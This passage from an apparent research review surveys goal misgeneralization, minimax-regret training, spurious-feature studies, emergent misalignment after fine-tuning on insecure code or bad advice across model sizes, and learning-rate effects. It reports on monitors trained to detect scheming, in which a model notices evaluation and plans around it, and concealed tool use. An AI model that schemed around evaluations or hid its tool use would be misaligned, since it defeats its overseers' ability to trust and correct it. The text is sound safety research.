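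The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy them all later. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after that, so they got fewer apples. They did not ignore apples altogether, so their behaviour fell between the intended strategy and a fixed preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

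A person watching the short episodes could have worked out that shields are useful only against monsters, because the agent earned points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But this kind of training strengthens actions that earn more reward in the situations the agent meets, without requiring the agent to work out what the points are for. The agent hardly ever met a situation without monsters, so it lost almost no reward by always preferring shields. In reinforcement learning, a disambiguating example has to make the wrong behaviour earn less reward, and it may not be enough that an observer could infer the right goal from it.

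Something similar happened with a language model that learned from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Its written instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

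In Monster Gridworld, the agent itself created the unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters. This makes it harder to collect the right examples in advance, because a weak agent may never reach that situation. In another game by the same team, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

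### Training against the worst case

If a wrong preference survives because the situations that expose it are rare, trainers could try to give those situations more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a way to do this without knowing the incidental feature in advance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes

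E_{θ∼Λ}[V(π, θ)]

where θ is a level, Λ is a fixed mix of training levels, and V is the expected total reward that the policy earns in a level. Minimax regret uses the shortfall from the best possible result in that level, known as regret:

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

It then looks for the policy that minimizes

max_Λ E_{θ∼Λ}[G(π, θ)]

The mix of levels is no longer fixed. An adversary chooses whichever mix gives the current policy the most regret.

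As an invented example, suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that 1% of levels are disambiguating, and that a policy with the wrong preference loses 0.8 in each of them. Its average loss on the fixed mix is 0.008. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well stop at this policy. An adversary would choose only disambiguating levels and raise the average loss to 0.8, so the policy would be far from optimal no matter how rare those levels were in the original mix.

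Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of both halves of this argument. In their version, training may stop anywhere within ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that range pursues the incidental goal perfectly after deployment and loses more than β × C, where β is the share of disambiguating levels in deployment and C is now the minimum loss used to define such levels. This shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policy within that range training finds, which simplicity bias can affect.

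Under minimax regret, by contrast, every policy within ε of the optimum loses at most ε in deployment. A policy that can observe which level it is in could act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

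- The adversary can choose from all the levels that might occur in deployment.
- The reward is correct in the rare levels as well as the common ones.
- The agent can see the whole level. A modified bound holds if it sees only part.
- The adversary finds the worst mix. If it falls short, the bound loosens in proportion.

The assumption about rewards seems the hardest to satisfy outside games. A game program can always detect whether the mouse reached the cheese, but a person or model grading a chatbot's answers is probably least reliable on unusual requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

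It also matters that the adversary selects levels for high regret, not just low reward. An adversary selecting for low reward would tend to select mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, where no agent could earn anything. These mazes have no regret, because no policy could have done better. When the team tried selecting for low reward, about 80% of the levels the adversary selected in one game were unsolvable under most training mixes, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

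### What minimax regret achieved in practice

The team tested three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in the second it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in ordinary levels and plentiful in the disambiguating ones, where a mouse that has come to value keys wastes time collecting more than it can use. The share of disambiguating levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with extra runs at zero and 100%.

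The regret-based methods store up to 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and train the agent on them. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also adds slightly altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could create new disambiguating levels only from existing ones.

Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be disambiguating in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL did best when the team gave it each level's true maximum reward, calculated with a search algorithm. It then succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

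Trainers rarely know the maximum reward possible in a level, so the team also estimated it as the highest reward the agent had earned there. This worked less well, and in the chest game ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in that game's disambiguating levels, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward there by luck. The estimated maximum was then too low, which made levels with high regret appear to have little.

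Even in the corner game, some agents failed for particular cheese positions. When the original mix contained no disambiguating levels, the standard methods had none to amplify, though a version of ACCEL that could create them still succeeded. The regret-based methods also took roughly twice as long to run. Longer ordinary training helped in the dish game when one level in a thousand was disambiguating, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

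The number of disambiguating levels needed also depended on how prominent the incidental feature was, much as Lovering and colleagues found for extractability in language models. The mouse's input had six layers marking the dish and only one marking the cheese. With one layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were disambiguating. Adding layers for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish, but affected the regret-based methods less.

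### Limits of diversity

Trainers can include the right variety only if they can anticipate or generate it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings with friends. "Book a restaurant" and "book whatever the user prefers" would have led to the same bookings during training, and few trainers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. Any dataset has countless features that never change, and most of them never cause trouble.

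Even the right kind of variety can slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences, each of which placed one of 100 "facts" (a source symbol paired with a target symbol) in one of ten templates of filler symbols. They varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared, while keeping the overall frequency of each fact and template roughly constant, and then tested the facts in templates where the network had not seen them. A fact that appears in only one template leaves open whether the target goes with the source symbol everywhere or only in that template. The same ambiguity arises with "admit uncertainty" and "admit uncertainty about medicine".

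After about 3,000 training steps, networks trained with intermediate diversity recalled facts best in new templates. By 16,000 steps, those trained with high diversity had caught up. Networks that saw each fact in only one or two templates had nearly perfect recall in familiar templates, but their recall in new ones mostly stayed poor. The exception was a set-up in which the facts always occupied the same positions, which provided a strong cue to their location. The best level of diversity therefore depends on how long the network is trained, and a short run may be too short to benefit from very varied data.

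The networks trained on low-diversity data had enough capacity to learn a solution that worked in every template. That solution would have fitted their training data perfectly, but training did not find it. Retraining the output layer on diverse data barely helped, which suggests that the rest of the network had not learned the necessary features. The image networks of Vasudeva and colleagues, by contrast, had learned the neglected feature and needed only a new last layer to use it. Factual recall in such small networks differs from preferences in a chatbot, so the exact figures probably would not carry over.

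Evidence from larger language models is mixed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a classifier on more kinds of misbehaviour helps it recognize a kind it has never seen. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They had a basic training set and seven further datasets, each with a different kind of misbehaviour, such as extreme flattery or concealed use of software tools.

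A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead because some of the seven kinds resemble each other. For example, training on one type of deception about tools helped with the other. The team therefore compared two ways of using the same six datasets to detect the seventh kind. They trained a single classifier on all six datasets, and they also trained a separate classifier on each one and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six flagged it. Both methods could benefit from similar datasets, but only the single classifier learned from all the variety at once.

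The single classifier did much better than the six classifiers on concealed tool use and on scheming, in which the assistant notices that it is under evaluation and plans around it. The two approaches performed about the same on most of the other kinds of behaviour. The comparison slightly favours the six classifiers, because each could wrongly flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they could flag more than 1%. Diversity may therefore help somewhat more than the results show, but the benefit was too uneven to rely on.

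### Varying the task and varying the topic

Most studies of emergent misalignment vary the topic of the questions, say from medicine to finance, but keep the type of request the same. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They then fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested each model on all twelve to see how far the harmful behavior spread.

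Misalignment spread more evenly across topics than across tasks. It was usually highest when the test questions involved the same task as the training data, even if the topic was different. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. The main results come from Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model. Results from two smaller models by other developers supported them.

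Some tasks may produce more misalignment than others partly because they leave more room for a harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room, while a request to summarize a passage about mathematics leaves very little. When Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, prompts with more room tended to produce more misalignment.

The same pattern appeared in their artificial dataset, where a small transformer learned tasks such as picking out the last step of a sequence. Each task had two possible answers, and the team arbitrarily labelled one of them "misaligned". After fine-tuning on misaligned answers for one task and topic, the network still gave many of them on other topics if the task stayed the same, but far fewer if the task changed, even when the topic was similar. Differences in opportunity cannot explain this, because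 the misaligned answer was always available. If the network had learned a completely general rule for giving the misaligned answer, its behaviour would not have depended on the task in this way.

This suggests that a developer who wants honesty to spread widely may gain more from varying the tasks in the training data than from varying the topics. But the study trained on only one combination at a time, so it did not test whether mixing tasks makes honesty spread more widely.

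In the artificial dataset, misalignment also spread further across topics for tasks that the network had learned well before the harmful fine-tuning, partly because those tasks were easier to corrupt. When Askin and colleagues divided the spread by the in-domain rate, the relationship weakened but did not disappear. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only six tasks. They propose that a network handles a well-learned task with the same internal computation on every topic, so a change made on one topic affects the others.

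Pretraining data also mattered, mainly for hard tasks. The team raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then trained the network to give aligned answers before the harmful fine-tuning. For the hardest task, misalignment on new topics rose from 20% to 37% of its rate on the fine-tuned combination. For the easiest task, the rate on new topics stayed between 15% and 18%.

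Good behaviour depended much less on the choice of data. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned language models on good answers from a single combination, misalignment usually fell almost to zero across a broad set of questions, whichever task had caused it. These models had already received extensive safety training, which may have made good behaviour easy to restore. It may be much harder to teach a model a good preference it has never had.

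## Model size and the amount of pretraining

Developers usually pretrain larger models on more text, so a small released model and a large one tend to differ in both the number of parameters (weights) and the amount of pretraining data. These two differences could affect preferences in different ways. More text may change which features a model can easily use, while more parameters give it more room to memorize examples that break a simple rule.

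### More pretraining text

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested how the amount of pretraining data affects RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. The researchers pretrained 12 copies from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published version, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

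The team fine-tuned every copy on 20 sentence-classification tasks in which two rules fitted all the training examples. One rule depended on grammar and the other on a surface feature, such as the sentence's length or whether it was in title case. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither. In the test sentences, the two rules gave opposite answers. These sentences also came from new templates, so a model could not succeed by recognizing familiar sentence patterns.

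A model cannot prefer a feature that it cannot detect, so the team also fine-tuned each copy on unambiguous tasks with a single feature. Most copies did very well, including many pretrained on only 1 million words. However, copies pretrained on fewer than 100 million words mostly failed to learn two of the four grammatical features. The team left the failed combinations of copy and feature out of its overall results.

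When both rules fitted the training examples, however, the copies pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical rule with any consistency, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The models needed far more pretraining to prefer grammatical features than to represent them.

The team then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating ones that supported the grammatical rule. With 10,000 training sentences, 0.1% is just ten. The share needed fell as pretraining increased:

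| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples at which the grammatical rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

The results also varied with the pair of features. Most copies ignored sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but strongly favoured title case over grammar. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted the label perfectly.

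Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model which features matter, and that this takes far more text than learning to represent them. Extractability, or how easily a model can learn to use a feature, might also explain their results. Passing a single-feature task shows that a model can learn the feature from thousands of clear examples, but gives little idea of how easily. Further pretraining may have kept making the grammatical features easier to extract even after the models could pass these tasks. If so, Lovering and colleagues' results would predict that the models would need fewer disambiguating examples, even if they had not separately learned which features matter.

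The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data. The team searched over model sizes for each quantity of text, so copies with different amounts of pretraining could also differ in size. RoBERTa-base was a single model, and its training text included news and web pages that the other copies lacked. The trend from 1 million to 1 billion words is therefore better evidence than the last step to 30 billion.

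### More parameters on the same data

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of image classifiers trained on the same data. One task was to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women. The other task used the waterbird images. They gave rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight in the loss so that every combination of label and incidental feature counted equally.

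Larger networks made fewer errors on average but more on the exceptions. In the hair task, the narrowest network got 25.6% of test images wrong in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image got more than 60% wrong in theirs. The waterbird experiment used a fixed pretrained image network and varied only the size of the classifier on top of it, so pretraining could not explain the result. A fairly small classifier had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while classifiers that fitted all the training images had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

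A large network can use the incidental feature for most images and memorize the exceptions. A small network cannot memorize them, and because they carry extra weight, it has to find a rule that works for them too, which usually means using the intended feature.

It could also use the intended feature and memorize the images where that feature is unclear. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the bias of training. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, training favours the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorized example adds to the weights. The cheaper solution is therefore roughly the one that memorizes fewer examples. If there are n training examples, m of them are exceptions, and the intended feature misleads in a share e of all examples, the incidental feature wins when

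m < e × n

For the invented values n = 3,000 and e = 16%, using the intended feature means memorizing 480 examples. Using the incidental feature requires less memorization if there are 300 exceptions, but more if there are 600.

The inequality shows why two conditions matter: exceptions must be rare, and the incidental feature must be a clearer signal than the intended one. In the team's simulations, extra size raised worst-group error only when both conditions were strong enough. When exceptions were as common as ordinary examples, large models did better on the worst group than any of the small ones. They also did best when the team removed the incidental feature.

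The third condition is that the harm from size appeared only when the team gave the exceptions extra weight. Without it, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, a 2025 theoretical study of ordinary training, offers one reason by proving that relying on an incidental feature can reduce error on data like the training data. Greater size therefore did more to stop extra weighting, a common remedy, from working than to create the preference for the incidental feature.

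Extra weight fails in large models because it matters only while the model still gets examples wrong or nearly wrong. Once a linear model can fit every example, long training gives the same solution with or without the weighting. Removing ordinary examples worked much better, because it raised the share of exceptions. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest left only 3.4% of the hair images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on everything, and its average error was about the same. With balanced data, larger networks did better on both measures.

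RoBERTa needed fewer disambiguating examples after more pretraining, whereas image classifiers with more parameters were less responsive to the few they had. The effect of parameter count may be weaker in a language model that sees each fine-tuning example only once, since it has less opportunity to memorize. Neither experiment measured how far a behaviour spreads to new topics.

### Model size and emergent misalignment

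Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest test of how model size affects generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, which came from four families and ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Using LoRA with rank 32, they trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. They repeated this with a second random seed for the open models, though data for one model's second run are missing.

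They then had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The measured effect is the average score after training on secure code minus the average score after training on insecure code.

Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), showed the effect in both runs, with average gaps of 3.7 and 1.1 points. Three other models showed it in one run. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between gap and model size was 0.67 (p = 0.012). OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the researchers used an outside estimate of 200 billion. When they fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

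Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment may require more than about 200 billion parameters to appear reliably. The correlation between size and misalignment depends on the models above that size, and they acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone, or differences between model families, could explain it. They also set each model's learning rate separately, so learning rate varied as well as size.

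Models of the same size gave quite different results. The base and chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same number of parameters, but the base version's average gap was 1.8 points, about half the chat version's. Of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, one had an average gap of 1.5 points and the other had essentially none.

The count of two models in twelve also depends on how noisy the scores were. The DeepSeek base model's gap of 1.34 points was not statistically significant, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's smaller gap of 1.00 was. Non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

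The medical results are harder to reconcile with a threshold. All 12 open models, including the one with 4 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned on the same 240 sentences. Some of this may be ordinary in-domain learning, because many of the sentences concern safety and harm, as does reckless medical advice. Results were more mixed on TruthfulQA, a less closely related set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Seven of the 12 models became less accurate on it, and the decline was again larger in larger models (r = 0.72).

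The choice of test also mattered for insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant drops in truthfulness in 13 runs, but significant misalignment on the unfinished sentences in only seven. The 13 included runs of Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so a size threshold found on one test may not appear on another.

### Evidence from smaller models

Two other studies seem to contradict a link with size. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) compared open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the larger models tended to be less misaligned (r = −0.63), but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). These figures imply a sample of about nine models. The study had only a 49.2% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it provides little evidence for a trend in either direction, and none about models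 above 32 billion parameters.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) induced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports rather than insecure code. Their result rules out a general minimum of 200 billion parameters, but the effect could still be larger in larger models.

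The choice of data could easily account for the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025), which found that Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

Other models show a similar difference. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found more misalignment after wrong advice than after insecure code, although they attribute this to how they generated the answers rather than to anything special about code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education led OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to give misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Before that training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.

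The format of the examples matters as well as their content. Li and colleagues kept the content of their training data but changed its format, for example by turning a medical question and its wrong answer into a request for a piece of code. Misalignment fell in every model and dataset they tested, by an average of 52.5%.

Insecure code can still affect models well below 200 billion parameters, but the effect seems weak and unreliable. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) notes that the original researchers reproduced their result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 8.0% of the time, and the effect of insecure code was not clearly different from that of its classroom version.

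Small models do not always become misaligned on Turner and colleagues' data either. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on each of the three datasets mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of the six trained models showed a significant effect, with a misalignment rate of 18%. The paper attributes the low rates to the chat data.

### Comparing models within a family

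Models from different developers differ in much more than size, so comparisons within a family are more informative. Domingues and colleagues allow two such comparisons. They fine-tuned eight open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on each of their 13 harmful datasets, using the same learning rate throughout. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. For each kind, if r₀ is the rate before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate afterwards, the effect is

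Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore counts as 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) compared the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then rated the most harmful of ten answers to each test prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

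The table shows average effects within each family. The scales differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Family | Training data | Effect by model size | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Insecure code | 4B: 0.0; 30B: 0.3; 235B: 1.1 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama 3.1 | Insecure code | 8B: 0.1; 70B: 1.5 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
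| GPT-OSS | Insecure code | 20B: −1.0; 120B: 0.2 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Qwen3 | 13 harmful datasets | 8B: 0.24; 32B: 0.20 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 13 harmful datasets | 4B: 0.22; 12B: 0.22 | Domingues and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia | Nano: 0.73; mini: 0.60; full: 0.80 | Vaugrante and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Nano: 0.21; mini: 0.56; full: about 0.40 | Vaugrante and colleagues |

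In all three model families that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, the larger model showed the larger effect, though neither GPT-OSS model's effect was significant. The two clear increases came from models with at least 70 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues' two comparisons went up to only 32 billion parameters and showed no increase. Size may therefore matter mainly among very large models, with other differences outweighing it among smaller ones, but the evidence for this is limited.

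The GPT-4.1 results show no consistent trend with model size. Vaugrante and colleagues set the learning-rate multiplier for the nano model to one-twentieth of the value they used for the other two, so the nano model's low score after training on insecure code may be partly due to the lower multiplier.

Across eight models, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much fine-tuning affected it. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters and an average effect of 0.57, though it also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. The least affected model had 27 billion parameters and barely changed. Because of that model's unusual design, LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the fine-tuning may have had little effect on it. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

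This study and Schreiber and Goldstein's both tested Llama-3.3-70B. It was the second most affected of Domingues and colleagues' eight models, with an average effect of 0.31 over the 13 datasets, but it showed no emergent misalignment when Schreiber and Goldstein trained it on insecure code. Insecure code also had a weak effect in Domingues and colleagues' study. After training on it, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original study's eight questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' own measure.

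Some of the differences between models may come from LoRA. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), misalignment varied a good deal between models under LoRA. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, misalignment was between 17% and 37% for every combination of model and dangerous dataset. A model that looks resistant may need a larger update than LoRA allows.

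It is also unclear whether size affects how far misalignment spreads or only how strongly a model learns the harmful behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment on the unfinished sentences usually appeared late in training on insecure code. A larger model might show more of it after the same number of steps because it had learned faster, and their correlations do not control for in-domain rates. Mukherjee and colleagues compared in-domain and out-of-domain rates, and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters fell roughly on the same line. That range is too narrow to show whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would have a higher out-of-domain rate at the same in-domain rate.

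## Learning rate and length of training

Experiments on learning rate and length of training seem to conflict. Image classifiers tend to rely more on the intended concept when they train at a high learning rate, while fine-tuned language models tend to generalize less in unwanted ways when they train at a low rate and for fewer steps.

The learning rate affects how far the weights move. If each step is small, the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next, so T steps at rate η move the weights by about ηT times the average gradient. A run of 100 steps at a rate of 0.02 then ends in about the same place as a run of 200 steps at 0.01. When steps are this small, lowering the rate without adding steps has much the same effect as stopping early.

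A large rate can also send the weights along a different path. Each update comes from a small batch of examples, so it contains some random error. If these errors are independent and have variance σ², their total effect on a weight after T steps has variance

η²σ²T = ησ² × ηT

Two runs with the same ηT (learning rate times number of steps) move the weights about the same distance, but the run with the larger learning rate accumulates more noise. Its steps may also be long enough to overshoot.

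### Classifiers with a few conflicting examples

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained classifiers on data with an easy incidental feature and a harder intended feature. The intended feature always matched the label, while the incidental feature matched it in all but a small share of the training examples. Only those examples distinguished the two features. In the test data, the incidental feature no longer predicted the label.

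Most of the networks trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training example correctly. This makes the comparison fairer than many, because the low-rate networks fit the training data as well as the high-rate ones.

The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates tried. The first four rows are for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and the last two are for a small fully connected network.

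| Training data | Intended feature | Incidental feature | Conflicting examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Shape of the digit | Colour | 2.5% | 68% to 92% |
| Pairs of digits | Left digit | Right digit | 2.5% | 85% to 96% |
| Digit with photograph | Photograph | Digit | 10% | 26% to 48% |
| Corrupted photographs | Object | Type of corruption | 10% | 35% to 48% |
| Strings of bits | Parity of a longer string | Parity of a shorter string | 10% | 55% to 86% |
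| Moons and stars | Shape | Position in the image | 10% | 74% to 81% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable, and larger networks gained more. On the coloured digits, the accuracy gap between the best and worst rates was about 3 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for a 50-layer version. On the task with digits and photographs, a fully connected network gained almost nothing (35.2% to 35.4%), even though a quarter of its training images were conflicting. The team tried only a tenfold range of rates on that task. Still, the pattern fits the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that large networks can memorize exceptions.

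The benefit of a large learning rate also appeared with other optimizers, including Adam, and with schedules that lowered the rate during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with no planted incidental feature, networks trained at low rates relied more on backgrounds and textures. Starting at a rate of 0.1 and reducing it to 0.001 by step 1,000 gave almost the full benefit, so the early steps seem to matter most. Continuing to train after the network had fitted every example barely changed test accuracy at either low or high rates.

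Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time. These are the best test accuracies that ResNet-18 reached with each:

| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Digit with photograph | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
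| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| Large learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Focal loss gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, and sharpness-aware training favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Large learning rates had only a small lead in accuracy, and two other settings did slightly better on the pairs of digits. Barsbey and colleagues argue for large rates based on a combination of benefits, including networks that keep more of their accuracy after pruning.

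Momentum and batch size also act similarly to the learning rate. Momentum carries part of each update into the next, which lengthens the effective step, and a smaller batch makes each update noisier. This may be why tuning either one did almost as well.

### Confident errors on the exceptions

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates help by making the network confidently wrong about the conflicting examples. At any learning rate, the network first learns the easy incidental feature, so it gets the ordinary examples right and the conflicting ones wrong. A large rate then makes its weights and outputs grow quickly, so its confidence becomes very high, even on the examples it gets wrong.

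A confident wrong answer adds much more to the loss than a confident right one. Suppose the network favours the right label by a margin α on ordinary examples and the wrong label by a margin β on conflicting ones, and that growth in the weights multiplies both margins by k. For large k, the loss is about e^(−αk) on an ordinary example and about βk on a conflicting one. The second divided by the first grows in proportion to k·e^(αk), so the conflicting examples come to dominate the total loss.

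The same thing happens to the gradients. As in the two-weight model, each example pushes on the score in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. Suppose 2.5% of the examples conflict and the margin is 2 in both groups. Each ordinary example then pushes with a strength of 0.12 and each conflicting one with 0.88, so the conflicting examples supply about 16% of the total. If the margin grows to 6, the pushes are 0.0025 and 0.9975, and the conflicting examples supply about 91%. The network then gets large updates away from the incidental feature, as though someone had added many more exceptions to the data.

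The two-weight model eventually reaches this stage at any ordinary learning rate. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a low rate puts too little pressure on a large network to drop the incidental feature, so the network keeps it and memorizes the exceptions.

Their measurements support this account. Across datasets, networks had higher test accuracy when conflicting examples reached a larger peak share of the loss in a training batch. The team also tracked individual units in ResNet-18 on the coloured digits. At a high learning rate, units that responded mainly to shape after about ten steps almost always still did at the end of training, while units that responded mainly to colour often changed.

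This evidence is correlational, however. The team also proved that the large updates fall mainly on the part of the network that uses the incidental feature. But the proof depends heavily on the assumption that the part using the intended feature has already settled, which rules out large updates to that part on conflicting examples.

### What large and small rates learn first

Li, Wei and Ma (2019) give an earlier explanation, based on the order in which a network learns different patterns, in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. They wanted to explain why an image classifier trained at a small learning rate is often ahead at first, on both its training images and new ones, but falls behind a classifier that starts at a large rate once the trainers lower that rate.

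Their theory uses data with two kinds of pattern. A simple linear rule can fit the first, noisy pattern, but learning it well takes many examples. The second pattern consists of a few nearly fixed vectors, which a network can memorize from few examples, but only with a more complicated, nonlinear rule. In the informal version of the theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorizable one, and 60% both.

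At a small learning rate, a two-layer network quickly memorizes the fixed vectors. It can then classify every example that contains one, so those examples produce little error and the network learns little else from them. It learns the noisy pattern only from the 20% of examples in which that pattern appears alone.

At a large learning rate, noise in the updates keeps changing which hidden units are active, and this disrupts the precise arrangement that the memorizable pattern requires. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from the full 80% of examples that contain it. When the rate falls, the noise falls too, and the network memorizes the fixed vectors of the other pattern without losing what it has learned. Its test error is lower mainly because it learned the noisy pattern, which is harder to generalize, from four times as many examples.

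Li, Wei and Ma tested the idea by adding a small patch of pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs. The patch indicated the label and was easy to memorize. About 20% of the training images showed only the photograph, 16% only the patch and 64% both. One network started at a learning rate of 0.1, which dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30 of 60, and another trained at 0.004 throughout.

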